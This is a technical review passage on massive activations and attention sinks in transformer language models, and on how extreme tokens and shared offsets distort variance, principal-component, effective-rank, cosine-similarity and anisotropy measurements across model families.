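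A clamping experiment from July 2026 suggests that the link between these large activations and attention to the first token also depends on the model. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) set the three coordinates with the largest values to zero or to their layer median throughout the residual stream. Average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama 3 8B, but barely changed in GPT-2 (0.547 to 0.550) and rose in Pythia-410m (0.640 to 0.713). Prediction loss rose in all three models, from 3.2–3.8 to 8.3–14.1, while clamping random coordinates added at most 0.18. So in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, these coordinates matter for prediction, but apparently not for keeping attention on the first token.

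Li attributes the difference to architecture, because Llama 3 8B uses RMSNorm and the other two use LayerNorm. But the three models also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't establish that normalization is the cause. The experiment covered only eight sequences, and clamping a coordinate for every token is a cruder intervention than changing a few values.

### Why training produces them

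The path from trigger to sink doesn't explain why training creates extreme values. Sun and colleagues proposed that models need a constant bias in attention and have no other place to store it. When they gave GPT-2 an explicit bias, in the form of an extra learned key and value vector, massive activations no longer formed. Owen and colleagues report that this doesn't prevent massive activations in every model.

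*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* emphasizes the placement of normalization more. Its main experiments trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changed one design choice at a time. The standard pre-norm model's largest activation was 3,818, and 46.0% of its heads had an attention sink. Also normalizing each block's output lowered the largest activation to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, while 44.7% of heads still had a sink. Replacing normalization with a bounded function applied to each coordinate separately cut the largest activation to 153 but raised the share of heads with a sink to 61.0%, so attention sinks can evidently exist without massive activations.

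Another explanation is that massive activations protect earlier layers from large gradients during training. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, note that when many later tokens attend to the first one, their gradients flow back to it. In the models they measured, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. Normalization layers shrink gradients more when their input is larger, so a very large activation at the first token reduces the gradient that reaches earlier layers.

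Chen, Lin and Yao tested the role of gradients by weakening those that pass through attention's value vectors, which a head copies from the tokens it attends to. One version changed only the backward pass. In a model with 300 million parameters, massive activations shrank considerably and attention sinks remained. This is good evidence that gradients matter, because an explanation based only on the forward pass would not predict it. The researchers don't rule out other influences, such as the optimizer and the data, and they tested only Llama-like models of up to 1 billion parameters.

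The gradient account explains why values become large but not what stops them from growing. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay is a large part of what stops them. The peak size of a massive activation was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay strength, so a penalty four times as strong would halve the peak. The result from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* is consistent with this. Without weight decay, the largest activation exceeded 12,000 and perplexity got slightly worse.

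These explanations can be partly reconciled. In a trained model, extreme values can help produce an attention sink, as in Llama 3 8B. During training, gradients from an attention sink can also favor larger values. The size of these values then depends partly on training settings, which is a reason not to treat it as a measure of the model's capability.

### The May 2026 survey

Chen and colleagues measured how large activations get in 27 open checkpoints (saved versions of models) from eight families. Their main analysis covers 24 of these, and the other three are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. They ran every model on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, reference material and other text in several languages. They recorded the largest absolute value in the residual stream, the block outputs and several other places. In four representative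 models, the maximum varied little across random subsets of 1,000 texts, with a standard deviation of at most 10.1% of the mean.

The models' maximum activations ranged from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. In 22 of the 24 main checkpoints, the maximum was in the residual stream. The table gives the largest value where the survey applied the 2024 criterion, which can be lower than the model's overall maximum. The table's ratios are calculated from the survey's figures.

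| Model | Largest value | Median for that token | Ratio | Meets criterion, per survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 573 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,650 | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,849 | yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,616 | yes |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.20 | 55 | no |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | no |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 | 0.225 | 742 | yes |
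| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.719 | 184 | no |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | 59 | yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,656 | 1.50 | 1,104 | yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,318 | yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 | yes |

Chen and colleagues report that 20 of the 24 main checkpoints meet the criterion, but their figures don't support this for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5-27B, whose ratios are below 1,000. Unless these two qualify at another layer or token, the count is 18.

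The checkpoints that fail do so in two ways. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a very large maximum, but the other coordinates of the same token are also large, so the ratio is too low. Qwen3.5-0.8B, 9B and 35B-A3B have modest activations throughout.

Within a family, larger models usually have larger maximum activations, although Gemma 2 9B has a lower maximum than Gemma 2 2B. Maxima differ much more between families and generations. They rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, then fell steeply in Qwen3.5. They also rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, but the Gemma 3 checkpoints were instruction-tuned and the Gemma 2 ones were not. Instruction tuning made little difference in the two smaller Qwen2.5 models and lowered the maximum of the 32B model from 30,848 to 22,144.

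Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks, had much lower maximum activations than dense models in the two available comparisons. Qwen3-30B-A3B peaked at 1,512, while the similarly large Qwen3-32B peaked at 35,328, 23.4 times as high. For the Qwen3.5 pair, the ratio was 14.0. Two pairs from related families are weak evidence, and the models in each pair may also differ in training. But GPT-OSS-20B, also a mixture-of-experts model, reached 43,008.

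The amount of training may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. In Ling-mini, the maximum rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, doubling the training from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowered the maximum from 3,818 to 1,848.

### What the differences mean for comparing families

Whether a model meets the criterion is a poor guide to whether its statistics are distorted. Qwen2.5-1.5B does not meet it, but its largest value, 7,968, still accounts for about 99% of the squared length of the token where it occurs. This estimate assumes that the rest of the token's 1,536 coordinates follow a normal distribution with a median magnitude of 13.9. Their squares then add up to about 650,000, while the square of the largest value is about 63 million.

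A raw comparison between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 could show a large gap in variance, or in the share of variance on the first principal component, simply because one family has far larger extremes. The problem remains even when both families meet the criterion, since Gemma 3 27B's maximum is more than 400 times Gemma 2 9B's.

The way the maximum activation changes with depth also differs between model families. Chen and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS it jumps in early or middle layers and then stays high. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma it grows more gradually and often peaks late, which fits less well with the idea that a single early block creates massive activations. The same relative depth can therefore fall on the plateau in one family and before the peak in another.

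Owen and colleagues ran each model with and without the special token that marks the start of a text, and found that this token makes a significant difference in Gemma. A comparison that includes the first token should therefore state whether each model's input began with the start token, and report the largest value and the first token's median at the layer used.

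## What do extreme values do to variance and principal components?

One token with a massive activation can account for almost all the variance in an activation matrix. The first principal component then points along that token's vector, and a statistic that is meant to describe thousands of tokens mostly describes one or a few of them.

### How one token sets the main direction

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove how strong this effect must be. Their theorem concerns the activation matrix before the column means are subtracted. When every token's vector is projected onto a single direction, the largest possible sum of the squared projections is $\sigma_1^2$, the square of the matrix's first singular value. The squares of all the singular values add up to the total squared length of the token vectors.

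Let $x_0$ be the vector of the extreme token and $\theta_i$ the angle between $x_0$ and token $i$'s vector. Define

$$M = \|x_0\|^2, \qquad R = \sum_{i \neq 0} \|x_i\|^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0} \|x_i\|^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

$M$ is the extreme token's squared norm and $R$ is the total for the other tokens. The alignment $\alpha$ is 0 if every other token is at right angles to $x_0$, and 1 if they all lie along it. The theorem states that

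$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The proof tries out one direction, that of $x_0$ itself. The extreme token contributes $M$ to the total for this direction, and token $i$ contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$. These contributions add up to $M + \alpha R$, and the best direction must do at least as well. Dividing by the total squared length gives a lower bound on the first direction's share:

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{M + R} \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

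If 99 tokens have a norm of 10 and one has a norm of 1,000, then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 9,900. The share is at least 1,000,000/1,009,900, or about 0.99, whatever directions the other 99 tokens point in. Because the norms are squared, a token with 100 times the norm counts 10,000 times as much.

It takes many ordinary tokens to dilute the effect. The bound is 83% when the same extreme token is among 2,000 tokens, and 50% when it is among 10,000.

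The theorem covers only the case of one extreme token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that if there are several, most of the squared length lies in at most as many directions as there are extreme tokens. In practice there are often fewer directions, because tokens with massive activations tend to have nearly the same vector.

### Centering removes an offset but not a spike

Principal component analysis subtracts the mean first, but this barely reduces the extreme token's effect in this example. Suppose the 99 ordinary tokens are at right angles to the extreme one and average to zero. The mean is then a hundredth of the extreme vector, with a length of 10. Subtracting it shortens the extreme vector from 1,000 to 990 and gives each of the others a component of −10 in the same direction. The sum of squares along that direction is 990² + 99 × 10², or 990,000, compared with 9,900 for everything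 else, so the first-component share is still 0.99.

Stacking many texts doesn't change this. If 1% of all tokens share the same extreme vector, centering removes only 1% of their squared length.

An offset that all tokens share behaves differently. Suppose each of 100 tokens is the sum of one common vector of length 100 and an individual part of length 10 at right angles to it. No token is longer than any other, but the uncentered share is again 0.99 because $\alpha$ is close to 1. If the individual parts average to zero, the mean equals the common vector, so centering removes the offset and leaves only the individual parts.

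An uncentered share of 99% can therefore come from either one extreme token or an offset. Recomputing the share after centering distinguishes the two cases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports its dimensionality measures on centered embeddings because the mean direction dominates the uncentered ones.

### Compression valleys

Earlier researchers had noticed that activations in the middle layers of many models seem to occupy very few directions, and then spread out again near the end. They called this a compression valley. The usual measure is an entropy computed from the singular values:

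$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

It is zero if all the squared length lies along one direction, and largest if the squared length is spread evenly across directions. One proposed explanation was that the model discards irrelevant information in its middle layers.

The theorem suggests a simpler cause. If $p$ is the lower bound on the first direction's share and $r$ is the number of nonzero singular values, then

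$$H \le -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1)$$

In the example with 100 tokens, the entropy is therefore at most 0.14 bits. An even spread over 100 directions would give 6.6 bits.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the connection in six models, using about 7,500 math word problems. Changes in the first token's norm from one layer to the next had a correlation of −0.9 (± 0.18 across models) with changes in entropy. The norm changes had a weaker correlation, 0.58 ± 0.25, with changes in the rate of attention sinks one layer later. Llama 3 8B is an outlier that pulls the averages toward zero, because its first token's norm is already very large in almost every layer and hardly changes.

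An intervention in Llama 3 8B gives stronger evidence. Removing what the first feed-forward block adds to the first token prevented the massive activation from forming. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to its usual 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations build up in several stages. Blocking one stage reduced the compression, and blocking all of them eliminated it.

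The massive activation clearly causes the drop in entropy, but it is harder to tell how spread out the remaining activations are. An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to only about 1.4 equally strong directions, which would be consistent with a large shared offset. But the paper labels the entropy in some of its plots as normalized, and on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.5 would mean a much wider spread.

"Compression" in the middle layers may thus describe one token. In the numerical example, the ordinary tokens use as many directions as they can, and the entropy is still close to zero. The recovery in late layers may also reflect a change in norms rather than directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the norms of ordinary tokens rise sharply there, so the ratio of the extreme token's norm to theirs falls from over 1,000 to less than 10. That raises the entropy even if the ordinary tokens'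 directions stay the same. Gemma 7B also enters its valley through a change in the ordinary tokens' norms, which start high, like the extreme token's, and then shrink.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nonetheless suggest that compression helps with classification tasks. They found that simple classifiers trained on activations do best at 25 to 75% of the model's depth, where entropy is lowest. But if one token causes the low entropy, this overlap in depth is weak evidence that the model has compressed the content of the text.

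### What happens without the first token

Dropping the first token would solve the problem if that token were always responsible. In November 2026, Delisle and Tan recomputed the first-component share at the middle layer of several models with different tokens left out, using texts of at most 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
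| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Llama and Qwen look similar when all tokens are included (97% and 99.9%) but very different when the first position is excluded (3% and 99.7%). We can't learn much about ordinary tokens from either comparison, because Qwen evidently has extreme tokens in later positions too.

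The first component's share of the variance can also stay high even when the exclusion removes much of that component's variance. In Qwen, the variance along the first component was about 770 times that of the other components combined before the first position was excluded, and about 310 times after. If the variance along the other components stayed about the same, the exclusion removed more than half of the first component's variance, but its share fell by only 0.2 percentage points. In Pythia-1.4B, the ratio fell by half, from 22 to 11, and the share was still 92%.

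In another experiment, which helps explain the models the rule works for, Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along the first component with the average for its position in the text. Prediction loss stayed at 2.60 in Llama-3.1-8B and barely changed in GPT-2, so in these models position alone determines nearly everything about this component that affects prediction. In Qwen-2.5-7B the loss rose from 2.58 to 4.44. The extreme values in that model don't occur at fixed positions, so a rule based on position can't find them all.

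Even within one model, the result depends on whether the text begins with a start token. Without the one its tokenizer normally adds, Llama-3.1-8B keeps a share of 91% after the exclusion. Periods and line breaks are a plausible cause, since they can also develop massive activations. By contrast, Gemma-2-2B's share without a start token is only 9% even before the exclusion.

Gemma's drop from 67% to 15% after removing special tokens probably comes from how they were removed. The exclusion deletes position zero of the stored array, which is not the start token if padding (filler that makes texts equally long) comes before it. When Delisle and Tan allowed texts of up to 512 tokens, deleting position zero left Gemma's share unchanged at 70.8%, as expected if every text had padding in front. Finding the start token by its ID rather than its position avoids this mistake.

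A few extreme tokens also appear to account for the high shares in Qwen models. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan left out every token whose norm was more than five times the median. This removed 0.8% of the tokens, roughly one per 128-token text, and cut the share from 99.7% to 2.9%.

The share also depends on text length. In Pythia-160M, it was 88% for pieces of 128 tokens, 67% for pieces of 512 and 33% for packed texts of 2,049. These numbers are close to what dilution predicts. If each piece contains a fixed number of extreme tokens, making it four times as long should cut the ratio of dominant to remaining variance from 7.1 to 1.8, which is a share of 64%. For 2,049 tokens, the predicted share is 31%. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different shares if they cut their texts to different lengths.

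### Measures of dimensionality

Many papers summarize the whole set of variances in a single number, the approximate count of directions in use. Let $p_i$ now be the fraction of variance along principal component $i$. The two most common measures are

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Both equal 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and $d$ if it is spread evenly over $d$ directions. Effective rank is the exponential of an entropy, so the entropy in the compression-valley studies is essentially the logarithm of effective rank, computed without centering the activations.

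A third measure, RankMe, applies the effective-rank formula to the singular values instead of their squares, which makes large directions count for less. The original version doesn't center the data, but the version in the table does. The table shows all three measures for 100 directions, where the first has a given share of the variance and the other 99 split the rest equally.

| First-component share | Effective rank | Participation ratio | RankMe, centered |
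|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 19.9 | 4.0 | 88 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.2 | 59 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 1.02 | 20 |

The other 99 directions have the same variance in every row. Only the variance of the first direction changes, which is enough to lower the participation ratio from 100 to about 1. Effective rank falls more slowly because it is more sensitive to the many small variances. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports both measures for this reason. It also recommends computing them separately for groups of tokens, such as the prompt and the early and late parts of the response, which would help show where a dominant direction comes from.

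*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) measured an effective rank of 1.06 out of a possible 1,024 at an intermediate layer of a healthy model. The minimum is 1, so the measure has almost no room to fall if the model deteriorates and can't serve as a warning sign. Dividing each token's activations by their root mean square raised the effective rank to 309. RankMe was not near its minimum even on the raw activations. The paper warns that some diagnostic code silently computes effective rank in place of RankMe, and at such a layer this could make a model seem to use one direction instead of many.

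### Effective depth

Extreme tokens can also distort comparisons between the layers of a model. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, estimate how many distinct states the residual stream passes through. They average each text's activation vectors at every layer, then compare layers by centered kernel alignment (CKA), a 0-to-1 score for how well two sets of activations agree on which inputs resemble each other. Effective depth works out as one over the average score across all pairs of layers, counting each layer's perfect match with itself. If $s_{ij}$ is the score for layers $i$ and $j$ in a model with $L$ layers, then

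$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} s_{ij}}$$

This equals $L$ if the layers have nothing in common and 1 if they are all the same. Real models score close to 1, but mainly because the stream accumulates what each layer adds. Even if every layer added an equally large and completely unrelated update, layers $i$ and $j$ (with $i < j$) would still have a CKA of $i/j$, and effective depth would be

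$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is below 2 for any number of layers. Gahtan and colleagues therefore report how far a model falls below this reference, and they caution against reading a low effective depth as a sign of unused layers. Fifteen of their 16 models were below the reference on the raw activations. They then repeated the measurement after scaling each token's vector to length 1.

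| Model | Peak norm of first token, relative to other tokens | Shortfall, raw | Shortfall, tokens scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5× | 41% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4× | 41% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310× | 24% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 203× | 21% | 42% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11× | −17% | 34% |

Much of the apparent difference between these model families came from token norms. In the raw numbers, Llama and Mistral appear to have noticeably more varied layers than OLMo-2, and only Gemma is above the reference. After the scaling, Llama, Mistral and OLMo-2 are practically the same, and Gemma is well below the reference like the rest.

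The likely reason is that a massive activation is present in some layers and absent in others. Where it is present, it can determine which averaged texts look similar, for example by their length, since a single extreme token weighs more in the average of a short text. In the other layers, similarity depends on content, so the two kinds of layer agree less, which raises effective depth.

The effect of the correction depends on its form. Removing the first principal component instead gave shortfalls of 39% for Llama and 31% for Gemma. Using only the vector at the second position left Llama's shortfall at 41% but reduced Qwen3.5-9B's from 41% to 16%. Gahtan and colleagues therefore treat these variants as sensitivity checks and keep the raw measurement as their main result.

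### Why one study found only 9%

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, May 2026) seems to contradict all this. It used effective rank and participation ratio to profile eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The coordinate with the largest variance accounted for only about 9% of the total on average, and between 1% and 17% in individual models. The top five coordinates together accounted for about 19%. Clipping these five at three standard deviations from the mean didn't change the ranking of the models.

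The choice of layer explains most of the gap. Chakraborty and colleagues took these measurements at the last layer. In a separate analysis, they found that the variance in the middle layers of all eight models was concentrated in essentially one direction. Delisle and Tan reported a first-component share of 93% at layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B and 11% at layer 23, the last one. In Pythia-160M, the share rose from 5% at the embeddings to 93% at layer 4 and was still 64% at the last layer, but it fell to 6% after the final normalization layer. The software library that Chakraborty and colleagues used normally returns the last layer's activations after that normalization, so the normalization probably contributed to their low figure.

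Token sampling does little to explain the 9% figure, which comes from a random sample of 2,048 of about 10,000 tokens from 100 texts. The sample should include about 20 first tokens, the same 1% share as in the full set. Random sampling would hide extreme tokens only if the sample were small enough to miss them.

The difference between a coordinate and a component could matter more, because a component can be spread over many coordinates. If one component held 90% of the variance and was spread equally over ten coordinates, each coordinate would hold about 9%. The largest coordinate's share of the variance is therefore only a lower limit on the first component's share.

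For the last layer, though, the participation ratio limits how large the first component's share of the variance can be. Since $\sum_i p_i^2$ is at least $p_1^2$, that share can't exceed one over the square root of the participation ratio. Using 1,000 texts, Chakraborty and colleagues report a participation ratio for Qwen2.5-14B of 0.004 as a fraction of its maximum, which is the model's width of 5,120. That is about 20 directions, which caps the first component's share at roughly 22%. This participation ratio is the highest across several text lengths, so the share may be larger at other lengths. Still, the result shows that this model's last layer can lack a dominant direction.

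The clipping test would be much less reassuring in a middle layer. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 for 1% of tokens and zero for the others. Those extreme values raise its standard deviation to about 100, so clipping at three standard deviations lowers them only to about 308. The variance falls from 9,900 to about 940, and if ordinary coordinates have a variance of around 1, this one would still dominate them. The test supports the study's rankings at the last layer, but in a middle layer, a few tokens could still determine the ranking almost entirely after clipping.

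## What do shared directions do to cosine similarity and distance?

A shared offset also distorts cosine similarity. In the earlier example, each token's vector is the sum of a common vector of length 100 and an individual part of length 10 at right angles to it. If the individual parts of two tokens are also at right angles to each other, the tokens share only the offset, yet their cosine similarity is 100²/(100² + 10²), or 0.99. The distance between them is 14.1 with or without the offset, because subtracting one vector from the other cancels it. However, a coordinate that varies a lot between tokens can account for almost all of the distance.

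### Anisotropy and the 2019 baseline

Activation vectors tend to point in similar directions, which researchers call anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured it as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in different contexts. In GPT-2, this average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) found averages between 0.86 and 0.99 in 21 models, with 0.99 in the fairly recent Qwen3-8B.

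The size of the offset accounts for much of this. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a ratio $r$, which is the typical distance of vocabulary items' average vectors from their common center, divided by the center's distance from the origin. If the vectors' deviations from the center are unrelated, their average cosine similarity should be about $1/(1+r^2)$. In GPT-2, $r$ is around 0.8 in the early and middle layers, which predicts an average cosine of 0.61, and 0.3 in the last layer, which predicts 0.92. Both predictions are close to Ethayarajh's measurements. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, $r$ is 0.6 to 0.7, so the average cosine should be roughly 0.7.

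*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also measures the offset as the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors. When all vectors have the same length, the square of this ratio nearly equals the average cosine, so the ratio adds little information.

Ethayarajh proposed correcting cosines by subtracting each layer's average cosine between random words. If a word's vectors in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the word's vectors are less alike than those of unrelated words, even though 0.95 seems high. After this correction, words from the same sentence in GPT-2 appeared no more alike than random words.

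Subtracting the baseline moves every score by the same amount, so it can't undo the compression. In the example with the offset of 100, cosines run from 0.98 for tokens with opposite individual parts to 1 for identical ones. After subtracting 0.99, they run from −0.01 to 0.01. Dividing by the gap between the baseline and 1 isn't reliable either. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a baseline of 0.988 for a Gemma-3 model, which leaves a gap of 0.012. Dividing by that gap multiplies everything by about 83, and the models' results ended up further apart than before.

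### Which coordinates make up a cosine

A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{x_i\,y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The vectors (2, 4) and (4, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and each coordinate contributes 0.4. Multiplying the second coordinate of both vectors by ten changes the contributions to 0.01 from the first coordinate and 0.98 from the second.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. Their most extreme case is XLNet, a 2019 language model with a width of 768. In its last layer, coordinate 667 has a mean of 180, which squares to 32,400. The other 767 coordinates have a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77, so their squares add up to about 460. If coordinate 667 were always exactly 180, two unrelated tokens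 would have a cosine similarity of about 32,400/32,860, or 0.99.

The measured average in that layer is lower, 0.884, because the coordinate varies across tokens. A token with a value of 20 in that coordinate would have a cosine similarity of only 0.68 with a token whose value is 180, even though both values are far larger than the typical coordinate.

Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest contributors and recomputed all the cosines to find out which coordinates determine the differences between pairs. The $r^2$ in the table is the squared correlation between the cosines before and after removal. An $r^2$ near 1 means the remaining coordinates already determine which pairs look similar, and an $r^2$ near 0 means they have almost no influence on it.

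| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | $r^2$ without top one | $r^2$ without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 2 | 0.612 | 32% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
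| Word2Vec (one fixed vector per word) | 0.130 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

After Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of the four transformers. Removing them also changed some of Ethayarajh's conclusions. In all layers, a word's vectors in different contexts were now clearly more alike than the vectors of random words, including in late layers of GPT-2, where the full vectors had shown no such difference.

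### A high average versus a distorted ranking

The average cosine is higher in layer 2 of GPT-2 than in layer 11 of BERT, but cosine similarity is far more distorted in the BERT layer. Removing one coordinate there almost completely changes which pairs are most similar. In the GPT-2 layer, the top three coordinates supply two thirds of the average cosine, but removing them hardly changes which pairs are most similar.

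The difference lies in whether the large coordinate varies. Suppose a coordinate is always 100 and the rest of each vector has length 10. If $\theta$ is the angle between the remaining parts of two vectors, the full cosine is

$$\frac{10{,}000 + 100\cos\theta}{10{,}100}$$

This lies between 0.98 and 1, but it ranks the pairs exactly as $\cos\theta$ does. If the coordinate is instead 100 for half the tokens and −100 for the other half, cosines are at least 0.98 when the signs agree and at most −0.98 when they differ. The average over random pairs is about zero, so the layer would appear to have no anisotropy, although nearly all the variation comes from the sign of one coordinate.

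Holmström and colleagues found an example of the harmless case. They scored how well a model mixes languages by checking how often a token's five nearest neighbors by cosine similarity include tokens from other languages. Subtracting the layer's mean vector changed this 0-to-1 score by an average of only 0.003, even though average cosines were as high as 0.99. Nearest neighbors depend only on the order of the similarities, so an offset can push the similarities closer together without changing which neighbors are nearest.

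The variation that distorts cosine similarity often has a trivial source. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant coordinates respond strongly to periods and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for pairs of tokens in other positions. Raw cosine similarity may therefore mostly reflect whether tokens come first in their texts.

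Timkey and van Schijndel also removed coordinates one at a time in the last four layers and measured how much the models' predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate cosine had very little effect on predictions. This mismatch was milder in BERT. Li found that clamping GPT-2's three largest coordinates sharply raised its prediction loss, but the interventions differ. Timkey and van Schijndel set a coordinate's gain and bias in a normalization layer to zero, so the coordinate still counted toward the divisor that rescales all the others. Li changed the residual stream itself throughout the model, which also changed the divisor.

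### Distance and standardization

Squared Euclidean distance is also a sum over coordinates:

$$\|x - y\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - y_i)^2$$

Each coordinate contributes twice its variance to the average squared Euclidean distance between random pairs, regardless of its mean. In layer 5 of BERT, for example, removing the top coordinate gives an $r^2$ of 0.38 between the original and new cosine similarities, but 0.99 between the original and new distances.

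Distances are unreliable where a few coordinates hold most of the variance. In layer 9 of GPT-2, removing the most variable coordinate leaves an $r^2$ of 0.990, but removing the top three leaves 0.002. These coordinates probably vary together, for instance because all three are extreme on the same tokens, so any one of them reproduces the pattern of the others. A check that removes only one coordinate can therefore miss how much the distances depend on the group.

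Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether cosines become more informative after standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the cosines of 4,577 word pairs with human similarity ratings. Standardization improved the agreement in all but the early layers of BERT. Earlier studies had described the last layers as losing word meaning, but after standardization these layers did about as well as the middle ones or better, so the apparent loss was mostly an artifact of a few coordinates.

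Subtracting the mean alone helped in most cases but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates have exceptionally high variance.

### The IsoScore objection

*IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) objects that average cosine doesn't measure anisotropy at all. In mathematics, a distribution is isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, wherever its mean is. Average cosine, however, depends heavily on the mean. Centering an elongated cloud of points brings its average cosine close to zero, just as it would for a perfectly round cloud.

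Their alternative, IsoScore, uses only the variances along the principal components. The published definition has several steps, but they simplify to a rescaled participation ratio (PR), the approximate count of directions in use:

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\text{PR} - 1}{d - 1}$$

IsoScore is therefore 0 for a line and 1 for a round cloud, wherever the points are centered. Like the participation ratio, it is sensitive to a single extreme token. Rudman and colleagues found scores below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT. The scores did not decline significantly from early to late layers, whereas earlier work based on average cosine had concluded that later layers are less isotropic.

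In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centering the activations of Pythia-160m lowered the average cosine between cluster centers from 0.362 to 0.002. The drop shows that there was an offset. The paper also calls it consistent with centers spread evenly around the origin, but centering produces an average near zero for most clouds, including very elongated ones.

Large models can have the same average cosine but spread their variance over very different numbers of dimensions. Holmström and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but OPT needs 3,477 principal components to cover 98% of the variance, while Qwen3 needs two. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) avoids confusing the two properties by reporting average cosine and IsoScore separately.

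Concentrated variance also predicts when cosine fails better than the average cosine between random pairs does. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared cosine with 18 other metrics on sentence pairs in 19 models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The best alternative's advantage over cosine correlated at 0.95 with the share of variance in the most variable coordinate, and at 0.69 with the average random-pair cosine. Without GPT-2, which puts 41% of its variance in one coordinate, the first correlation was still 0.91.

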